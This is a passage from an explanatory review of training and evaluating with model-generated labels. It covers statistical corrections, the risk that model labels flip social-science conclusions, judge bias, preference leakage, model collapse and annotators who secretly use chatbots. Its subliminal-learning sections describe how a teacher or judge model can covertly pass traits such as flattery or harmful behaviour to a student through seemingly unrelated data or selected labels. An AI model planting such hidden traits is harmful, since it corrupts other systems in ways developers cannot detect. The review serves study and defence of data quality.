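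Sometimes the developer needs a total more than the individual labels, such as the share of comments that are toxic or how often users prefer a new model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to combine many model labels with a few human ones. The human sample measures the model's average error, and the estimate subtracts it:

estimate = average of f over N items + average of (Y − f) over n items

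Here f is the model label and Y the human label, each 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The N items have only model labels, and the n items have both. The variance, which measures the estimate's random error, is

variance = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

Suppose a model marks 62% of 10,000 items positive. People and the model both label a separate random sample of 500 items, and the model makes 40 false positives and 15 false negatives. The average of Y − f, the human label minus the model's label, is (15 − 40) / 500 = −0.05, so the corrected estimate is 57%.

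For the variance, Var(f) is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. The model and the human differ on 55 of the 500 items, so Var(Y − f) is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075. This gives

0.2356 / 10,000 + 0.1075 / 500 = 0.000239

and a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone would give √(0.57 × 0.43 / 500), or 2.2 points. Matching the smaller error with human labels alone would take about 1,030 of them.

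The model in this example is right 89% of the time, but it only doubles the value of the human labels. Having it label more items would barely help, because nearly all the remaining error comes from having only 500 human labels. Even with unlimited model labels, those 500 would be only as useful as 1,140 human labels on their own.

A poor model makes the estimate less precise. If it made 80 errors of each kind, Var(Y − f) would be 0.32, higher than the variance of the human labels, and the developer would do better to ignore the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying every model label by a number λ. A λ of 0 uses the human labels alone, and a λ of 1 gives the original method. With a well-chosen λ, the variance is never higher than with the human labels alone. In the first example the best λ is about 0.75, and the 500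 human labels then give an estimate as precise as about 1,170 would without the model.

The gain depends on the correlation between human and model labels, as *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) also notes, citing earlier work. With plenty of model labels and the best λ, the estimate's variance is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation. The example's correlation of 0.78 removes about 60% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.5 would remove only 25%.

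The method assumes that the human labels are right and come from a random sample of the same population, but it assumes nothing about how good the model is. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model must not have learned from the items in that sample. In the paper's tests on housing data, reusing training data made the intervals too narrow. A developer who adjusts a prompt until it does well on the 500 items makes the same mistake. The paper also shows that if an item's chance of getting a human label depends on the unknown answer, every method gives a biased result, including one that uses only human labels.

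A developer can sample uncertain items more often than others, provided every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the calculation accounts for those chances. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) uses these selection probabilities to split a fixed budget between full human labels and preferences over model outputs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also lets the developer check results as they arrive and stop once they are precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval loses its guarantee if the developer stops as soon as the interval looks good.

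The hardest assumption to guarantee is that the human labels are right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that annotators may rely on AI help, so label quality depends on their effort and on how the buyer pays for it. In the example's worst case, every annotator pastes in the model's own answers. The correction becomes zero and the estimate returns to 62%, which is wrong by 5 points. The standard error falls to 0.5 points, so the estimate looks three times as precise.

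Prediction-powered inference also corrects only the total. It shows that the model overcounts positives by about 5 points, but not which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so it can't clean a training set.

### How often model labels change a study's conclusion

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to test whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often such a conclusion changes when a model supplies the labels. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and collected 13 million labels from 18 models. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, they used human labels to test whether two groups differed significantly, then repeated the test with model labels.

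| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False difference | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Reversed difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The first row covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover the rest. The overall risk weights the two groups equally. By this measure, the smallest models' labels were barely better than random ones. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

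High accuracy reduced the risk but didn't remove it. On one task, a model with an F1 score of 93% still had a 50% risk. This can happen when a model makes more errors in one group than in the other. Suppose 30% of 1,000 texts in each group are positive, and a model labels one group perfectly but adds 100 false positives to the other. The model is 95% accurate overall, but its labels show 30% positive texts in one group and 40% in the other, a highly significant difference that doesn't exist. Baumann and colleagues also found that strong agreement among human annotators didn't predict a low risk, and that a model could pass the alternative annotator test and still lead to wrong conclusions.

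These rates probably overstate the risk with a 2026 model, because the models tested are now old and the risk fell as models became more capable. Errors were most common when a result was close to the significance threshold, where a second group of annotators might also have changed the conclusion. However, Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

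They then compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. Replacing some model labels with human ones left the rate of false differences at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model labels cut it to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference is a correction similar to prediction-powered inference. It selects likely model errors for human labelling, and it brought the rate close to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections missed many more real differences than uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. How the researchers picked the items for human labelling had little effect.

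The lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels and no model labels. In theory, though, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as human labels alone. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the guarantee applies to the best λ, while a researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample. Baumann and colleagues found that adding labels from a strong model could still reduce the risk when people can label only a handful of items.

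The choice therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm. A researcher announcing a new effect should use human labels alone or a corrected estimate, since both limit false differences. Someone screening for effects to study later may accept more false differences to miss fewer real ones.

No correction helps if a researcher tries several models and prompts and reports only the combination that gave the desired answer. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, at least one combination produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had none, and at least one reversed the result for 68% of those with a real difference. They recommend registering the models, prompts and selection rule in advance, then reporting the results from every combination tried.

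## What training on model labels does to the trained model

How much wrong labels harm training depends on their pattern as well as their number. A judge's random mistakes partly cancel out, but the trained model learns a mistake that the judge keeps making.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, each with a concise answer and a padded one, and careful annotators would prefer the concise answer in 700 of them. Two judges label the pairs, and each gets 300 wrong. The first judge's mistakes are random, so it mislabels 210 of the pairs where the concise answer should win and 90 of the other 300. The concise answer wins 490 + 90 = 580 times. The second judge's mistakes all favour the padded answer, so the concise answer wins 700 − 300 = 400 times.

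A reward model that knew only which answer was longer would learn a score gap of log(wins / losses):

| | Concise answer wins | Its lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators | 70% | 0.85 |
| Judge with random errors | 58% | 0.32 |
| Judge that favours length | 40% | −0.41 |

The random errors weaken the preference, but the length bias reverses it. Labelling a million pairs wouldn't help, because the shares would only move closer to 58% and 40%.

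A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) represents a biased judge by adding a fixed error to the true scoring rule:

judge's score = true score + μ × bias

Here μ is the strength of the bias, and a larger μ produces more labels that disagree with the truth. In the example, the bias term would be the answer's length. Given enough labels, a reward model learns the judge's whole score, including the bias term. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding too heavily, so a model trained on their labels would learn to be too brief.

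Human annotators also make systematic errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators working under the same conditions can err in the same direction, and that training against the resulting reward model can make the bias more visible. But tendencies vary across a diverse group of annotators, while a single model judge has the same tendencies on every pair it labels.

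Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how random label errors affect reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some human-labelled pairs. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the pairs were swapped, or 33% for a larger model. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a good deal of damage.

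Random label errors also made the reward model rely more on answer length, as the labels carried less information about quality. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, at which point the labels held no information about which answer was better.

The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the training signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Judges probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so tests that spread errors evenly can understate the harm from mislabelling.

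*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a milder kind of noise, replacing labels with random ones instead of swapping them. A random label is often right by chance, so replacing half the labels does less harm than swapping half. Accuracy on one benchmark was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2% with all of them (guessing would give 50%). Performance was stable under a noise the paper calls "systematic shift", so not every consistent error is harmful. For instance, a judge that overstated every preference by one step would still pick the right winners.

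### Models trained on human and on model labels

The most direct way to measure the combined effect of a judge's errors is to train one copy of a model on human preferences and another on model preferences, then have people compare their outputs. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023 and found little difference for summaries and helpfulness. Their study is still the standard reference, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) and the 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* cite it as evidence that model labels can match human ones.

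In 2025, Xu and colleagues studied mixed labels, and Liu and colleagues studied human help with filtering. Neither set of experiments shows whether training on preferences from a current judge model alone would produce a better model than training on human preferences.

### Preference leakage

Using a model to evaluate such experiments can introduce a bias called preference leakage. If the evaluator also supplied the training data, or is related to the model that did, it may rate the trained model too highly because their preferences are similar.

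Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained three copies of a small model, one on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the copies against one another. For any two copies, they calculated

leakage score = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

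where the average covers the copy's own teacher and the other copy's teacher. If a copy won 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other teacher did, its score would be (62 − 50) / 50, or 24%. The published scores average the results for the two copies.

With Mistral 7B as the small model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues then varied the link between judge and training data for the first pair of teachers:

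| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between answers | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to ordinary preference labelling. The small model first learned from human-written examples, then trained on the judge's choices through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. In this setup, the judge's labels alone produced less than a quarter of the leakage that judge-written answers did. When Li and colleagues mixed judge-written answers with human-written ones, the leakage score rose with the judge's share, and they found no safe threshold.

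The leakage score compares judges with one another, so it can't show which of them is right. Each copy may be better at meeting its own teacher's standards. But when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style explains about half the effect. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. A developer can reduce the problem by having people or an unrelated model evaluate the answers.

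### Subliminal learning

In preference leakage, a trained model picks up visible features such as style. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that appear unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved, say, owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher trained on 10,000 of the lists, while a control student trained on lists from a teacher with no such instruction. The researchers then asked both students for their favourite animal.

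The original finding held up, though not for every trait or model. The effects were largest when the teacher was told to love a politician. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher told to love Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers told to love those animals, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. Inspecting the data would have done little to reveal the teacher's preference, since a simple classifier trained to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists did barely better than chance.

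Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One explanation is that the instruction to love owls changes the teacher's internal state, which slightly alters its probabilities for every word and number. A student that starts from the same weights can learn to imitate the altered lists by making a similar internal change, which also makes it prefer owls.

The training method makes a large difference to how much of a teacher model's preference the student picks up. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, the fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest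 possible add-on did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

These results correct the conclusion of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect depends on LoRA. They used one learning rate for add-ons of every size, which suited some sizes much better than others. Their finding about prompts still matters for testing. One student named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one. A developer who tests a model under a different prompt could miss the trait.

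### Traits that pass through labels

The students in those experiments copied a teacher's text, whereas a judge supplies only choices or scores. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choices alone are enough. A neutral student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge with the same weights as the student calculated how much more probable each list became when the judge's instructions said it loved cats. The list with the largest increase became the preferred answer and the one with the smallest the rejected answer.

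After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control's. With the labels reversed, it was 7.9 points lower than the control's. The difference between the original and reversed labels was about 13 points for cats and lions but only 1.4 for pandas.

This labeling method is unusual because it reads the judge's probabilities for whole lists and keeps only the two extremes. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge choose between two lists in the ordinary way, the effect was weak and inconsistent. If the bias had passed to the student, the student trained on the judge's labels should have shown a stronger preference for the target animal than the one trained on reversed labels. That happened on none of the questions about cats, 12% of those about lions and 34% of those about pandas. Judges that had already been trained on biased data were better at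 passing on the bias for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found small effects when a judge scores a student's answers during reinforcement learning. The judge again preferred one animal, and it scored each text by the probability it gave that text. The student wrote only numbers or invented syllables. Of 48 combinations of models, animals and text types, Kim and Choi excluded two and detected a transfer in 17. An effect of 0.035 on their scale, which is within the range they found, changes the odds between two animals' names by about 7%. In several of the 17 cases, the animals the student named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student. They also report that a judge's preference for rude or harsh answers could reach the student, which would matter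 more than a favourite animal.

A model can also pass on a trait by choosing which existing preference pairs to keep, without changing any labels. The method, called logit-linear selection, ranks pairs by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" increases a model's preference for the winning answer over the losing one. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small model used this method to pick 25,000 pairs from 740,000, with an instruction that described either flattery or harmful behaviour. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the chosen trait more than training on a random subset did. The trait also transfers when the student is a different model from the one that selected the pairs.

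The experiment selected for the trait by keeping only the 3% or so of pairs that fitted it best. A filter designed to find good answers would probably have a much weaker effect, but checking whether each remaining label was right would not reveal it. A developer can look for it by training a second model on a random sample of the unfiltered pairs and comparing how the two models answer unrelated questions.

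### Model collapse

The experiments so far mostly involve one round of training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated rounds, in which each new model learns from text written by the previous one. Rare material disappears first, and later models produce a narrower and less accurate version of the original data. The paper calls this model collapse.

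Part of the cause is chance. If one text in 1,000 expresses a certain view, the probability that a sample of 1,000 texts contains no example of it is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a sample contained no examples of a particular view, a model that copied the sample perfectly would never express that view, so it could not reappear in later models trained on its output. Real models also copy their training data imperfectly, which adds errors.

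Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained later generations only on generated text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The first model had a perplexity of 34, and later generations were 20 to 28 points higher. Including a random 10% of the original data in every generation kept the increase small.

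Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that the damage comes from throwing the old data away. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed the same or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

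They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If the first model's error from noise is e, then after n generations:

- Replacing the data gives an error of n × e.
- Accumulating the data gives an error of at most e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

After ten generations, the error is 10e with replacement and at most 1.55e with accumulation, where it never exceeds about 1.65e however many generations follow. Even with accumulation, error rose slowly in an experiment with pictures of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated images.

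Researchers have since disagreed about how much synthetic data is safe, partly because they define collapse differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error that stops falling need not rise without limit. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) says that keeping a fixed share of real data can prevent collapse but isn't required. In the accumulation experiments, models avoided collapse even though the real share shrank towards zero.

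### Checking synthetic data with an outside verifier

A verifier that rejects bad items can add information that the generating model lacks. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) show this in *Beyond Model Collapse* with a small model trained to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth on 20% of problems. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was within 1% on 60% of problems, but the model's confidence did not help identify it.

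Their theory applies directly to labels, because it assumes that the questions are real and a model supplies the answers. Suppose the verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. For a simple two-class problem with unlimited data, training succeeds if the model's error rate is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering as long as the original error rate is below this limit. Above it, the trained model learns the opposite of the truth. With no filtering, φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit is 50% wrong labels. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%.

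The verifier needs to make different mistakes from the labelling model. Suppose a judge mislabels 60% of the pairs that contain a padded answer, and the verifier also favours padded answers, so it keeps right and wrong labels equally often. The limit for those pairs is then back to 50%, which the judge's error rate exceeds, so the trained model will learn to prefer padding even if the verifier works well on the rest of the dataset. A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. Llama 3 was worse than Llama 2 at selecting summaries that Llama 2 had written.

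Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated rounds of generating synthetic data, verifying it and retraining on it. In their linear model, each round brings the trained model closer to what the verifier accepts as correct, while the influence of the original data fades. A slightly biased verifier can therefore help at first by removing random errors, but do harm later as the trained model picks up the verifier's bias.

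In one experiment, an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds when a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of its output. Its final error score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had itself been trained on those 60,000 images, and with weaker verifiers the model stopped improving early or got worse. In a test on news summaries, the verifier scored each summary against a reference answer. In both cases, the verifier supplied information that the model being trained didn't have. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that verified synthetic data can sometimes train a better model than the full human-written dataset.

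A single round of model labelling won't necessarily cause collapse. If a fixed judge labels answers to real users' prompts, no model is learning to reproduce its own text, and the main risk is the judge's bias. The risk of collapse increases if the trained model writes the next round's answers, or if the next judge learns from the last judge's labels. Evidence on repeated labelling is mixed. In a second round of Magistrali and colleagues' experiment, the hidden preference grew for all three animals when the student imitated the preferred lists, but shrank for all three when the student was trained with DPO.

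### Diversity of opinions and style

Preference training can reduce the range of a model's answers even when every label is correct. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives two opinions equally often, and 70% of people prefer the first. A well-fitted reward model scores the first opinion log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first opinion 70% of the time, matching the public. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

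This happens with both human and model labels, but a model judge changes the share of labels each view starts with. If 70% of people hold one view and the judge always picks it, the labels leave out the other 30%, and the reward model can't learn that people disagree. Soft labels, which record the judge's probability for each option, help only if those probabilities match how opinion is actually divided.

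Filtering can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues note that their image verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of digit that were harder to generate. They also cite theoretical work in which repeatedly selecting the highest-reward outputs eventually eliminates variety. More evidence of this kind exists for images and text than for opinions.

In Li and colleagues' preference leakage study, a small classifier could tell which of three large models had taught a student from the student's answers alone. It was right 82% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. This is the clearest sign that a teacher's style spreads to its student, but those students were trained to copy whole answers, so the figure probably overstates the effect of training on labels alone. A developer can measure how much training narrows the range of opinions a model expresses by asking it the same contested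 question many times before and after training, then comparing both sets of answers with a survey of the people who will use it.

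## How model answers end up in labels sold as human

A developer can test a dataset for the biases of the model that labelled it, but has no reason to do so when the labels are sold as human. The developer may also pay human rates for labels that reflect a chatbot's preferences.

Suppose a company orders preference pairs on medical questions and specifies that doctors in Spain must choose the better answers. The order can go wrong in four ways:

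- A doctor pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice.
- The labelling software displays a model's choice, and the doctor accepts it without forming a separate opinion.
- A doctor passes the identity check, then lets someone in another country use the account.
- A doctor clicks at random to finish sooner, or picks the worse answer on purpose.

A label pasted from a model doesn't come from a human, though it may well be correct. A model's suggestion that a doctor accepted is harder to classify, because the doctor could have rejected it. A label from a borrowed account may be a real human judgement, but from someone the company didn't hire. Careless and hostile labels come from the person the company hired, but they are worthless. A check that stops one of these problems can miss the others. Verifying a doctor's passport doesn't prevent pasting, and a record of keystrokes won't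 show that a doctor clicked without reading.

*Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), a blog post about models that learn from model-written text, quotes a 2023 article by Josh Dzieza about a Kenyan annotator who ran several accounts in several countries. The annotator said ChatGPT let him finish $10 tasks in minutes and that he got high marks for quality. When Dzieza spoke to him, he was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria.

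### Estimates of undisclosed model use

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first estimate of how often annotators paste a model's answer. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They expected each summary to take four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who got the summary from ChatGPT in one minute would earn $60 an hour.

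Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers supplied 46 usable summaries. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish older human summaries of the same abstracts from summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on the new ones. It rated 21 of the 46, or 46%, as more likely than not to be synthetic. At a 98% probability threshold, the number fell to 15, or 33%. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% reflects only the choice of threshold. With so few summaries, the 95% interval is 20% to 45% for the strict threshold and 31% to 61% for the loose one.

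Records of the workers' typing give the estimate some support. At the strict threshold, the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Pasting alone is weak evidence that a worker used a model, because many workers copied phrases from the abstract. But the classifier flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that had less than 10% overlap with the abstract.

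The result is weak evidence about other labelling work. Veselovsky and colleagues chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a model, so workers were unusually tempted to use one. They cautioned that tasks less suited to a model might give a different result. Tagging short comments is one example, since pasting each one into a chatbot could easily take longer than reading it. The estimate also comes from a single marketplace, now closed, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Models and people's habits have changed a great deal since.

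Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants on Prolific for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, and 34% said they had used models to help them answer open-ended questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Xu first heard about the problem from a colleague who noticed survey answers that were longer than usual, had fewer typos and were suspiciously nice. Prolific promises that it has vetted its users' identities, but a real person can still submit a model's answer.

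Unlike the Mechanical Turk estimate, the 34% is a share of people, so someone who used a model for one answer counts as much as someone who used it for all of them. "Help" can also mean anything from correcting grammar to writing the whole answer. Some participants may not have reported their use, which would make the true share higher.

Suspected model use can differ widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. The share of participants suspected of using a model for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98% from earlier work, so a high approval rate did not guarantee unaided answers.

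These figures are also uncertain. Each version of the survey had only about 50 participants, and the researchers inferred model use from signs such as pasted text but could not confirm it. Someone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it out could have escaped notice. That may partly explain why suspected use on Prolific was so much lower than the 34% who admitted it to Zhang and colleagues, although the two teams also asked about different things.

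In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 reported seeing model use in their data.

The survey counted researchers, so 44% is not the share of answers that models wrote. If each of the 100 researchers had collected 1,000 answers and the 44 had each found 10 model-written ones, these would make up 0.44% of the total. If the 44 had each found 500, the share would be 22%. The survey result would be the same in both cases.

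The other 56 researchers may have had clean data, missed the model's answers or never looked for them. Among respondents with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen model use, a higher rate than among those with one or two years. Velutharambath and colleagues take this to suggest that some use goes undetected. But experienced researchers have probably run more studies and so had more chances to see it. Researchers who had encountered the problem may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

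More than half of the 44 researchers excluded the suspect answers, but 27% kept them with a warning label and 14% kept them without any special treatment (some did more than one). A published dataset can therefore contain answers that its own makers believed came from a model. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, which did not ask them to avoid it.

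| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summaries that a classifier flagged | 33% to 46% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Participants who reported using a model | 34% |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants with at least one suspect answer | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on Mechanical Turk |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | Researchers who had seen model use | 44% |

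All four studies concern written answers, so they don't measure how often annotators use a model when choosing between two answers or ticking a box, which is how people supply most preference labels. Dzieza's example shows that some annotators use a model for such judgements, but one case can't show how many do.

### Dismissals from OpenAI projects

Vendors select the contractors who train commercial models and review their work, so the behaviour of crowd workers on small research tasks is weak evidence of how these contractors behave. Some contractors still use models to do their work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for doing so. On one OpenAI project, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the answers.

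One contractor told Cox that AI use was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Some contractors review other contractors' work. Their written instructions prohibit AI detection tools as unreliable and ban reviewers from using AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work, but they are supposed to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use. This secrecy makes sense, but it also gives a wrongly accused contractor few specifics to rebut.

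Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Labels a worker has already delivered can stay in the dataset after the worker is removed, so a buyer should also ask what the vendor does with those labels.

The reports rest mainly on anonymous contractors and internal documents, and they don't give a rate. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Since OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, hundreds of dismissals could still be a small share of them.

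Dismissals also leave out workers whose AI use goes undetected. In mid-2026 Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that multiple whistleblowers had described trainers using chatbots to do their work. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* quotes the article, and Infrapink reposted passages about two of these workers on a discussion site. A trainer called "Alice" said that only the "sloppiest of users" get caught, because anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. "Bob" had secretly used AI on training tasks for the platform Outlier, which then promoted him to a role that included catching others who did the same. He searched random screenshots of workers' desktops for signs of AI models, while managers wavered between tolerating AI use and banning it.

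If Alice is right, dismissals mostly remove annotators who use models carelessly and leave the model labels that are hardest to spot. But she knows only that her own methods have worked so far, and she can't tell how many equally careful users have lost their jobs.

### Accepting a suggested label

Annotators who accept a model's suggestions may be doing what the buyer asked. Many labelling tools show a model's label for a person to confirm or change, which is meant to save time while keeping human judgement. The risk is anchoring, the tendency to settle on the first plausible answer seen.

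Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and could apply as many as they liked. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

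One group of annotators worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list of tags, as a list described as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the screen. Each annotator worked under only one of these conditions.

| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three annotators also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
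| Average seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66 to 79 |

The suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of annotators chose, and telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but worked no faster, though they may have spent some of their time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

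Schroeder and colleagues then treated each set of majority labels as ground truth and scored GPT-4 against it. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the difference came from the human labels. Llama 3.1 70B's score similarly rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions.

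The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the public. Unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts. With GPT-4's suggestions, they applied it to 19, and the label went from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to tied for second most common. A health department planning a campaign could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

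Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since an unaided annotator choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion could remind them of it. The experiment can't distinguish these improvements from anchoring, because its only standard was the majority label from unaided annotators, and people agreed only weakly or moderately on this task. Schroeder and colleagues tested only crowd workers making subjective judgements, and experts might resist poor suggestions better.

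Model answers in the labels are most dangerous when a developer uses those labels to judge the same model, as in the alternative annotator test. Annotators making a reference set should therefore label the items before seeing any model's answer.

Suggestions do less harm when the annotator can check them against evidence. The experts in Gu and colleagues' study recorded details of political events and could compare each suggestion with the news article. An annotator deciding whether a remark expresses "hope" has no such source.

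### Accounts worked by someone else

Labelling companies often pay people according to where they live, so an account registered in a rich country is worth money to someone in a poor one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in such accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, including accounts for Prolific, CrowdGen and Scale AI's Outlier.

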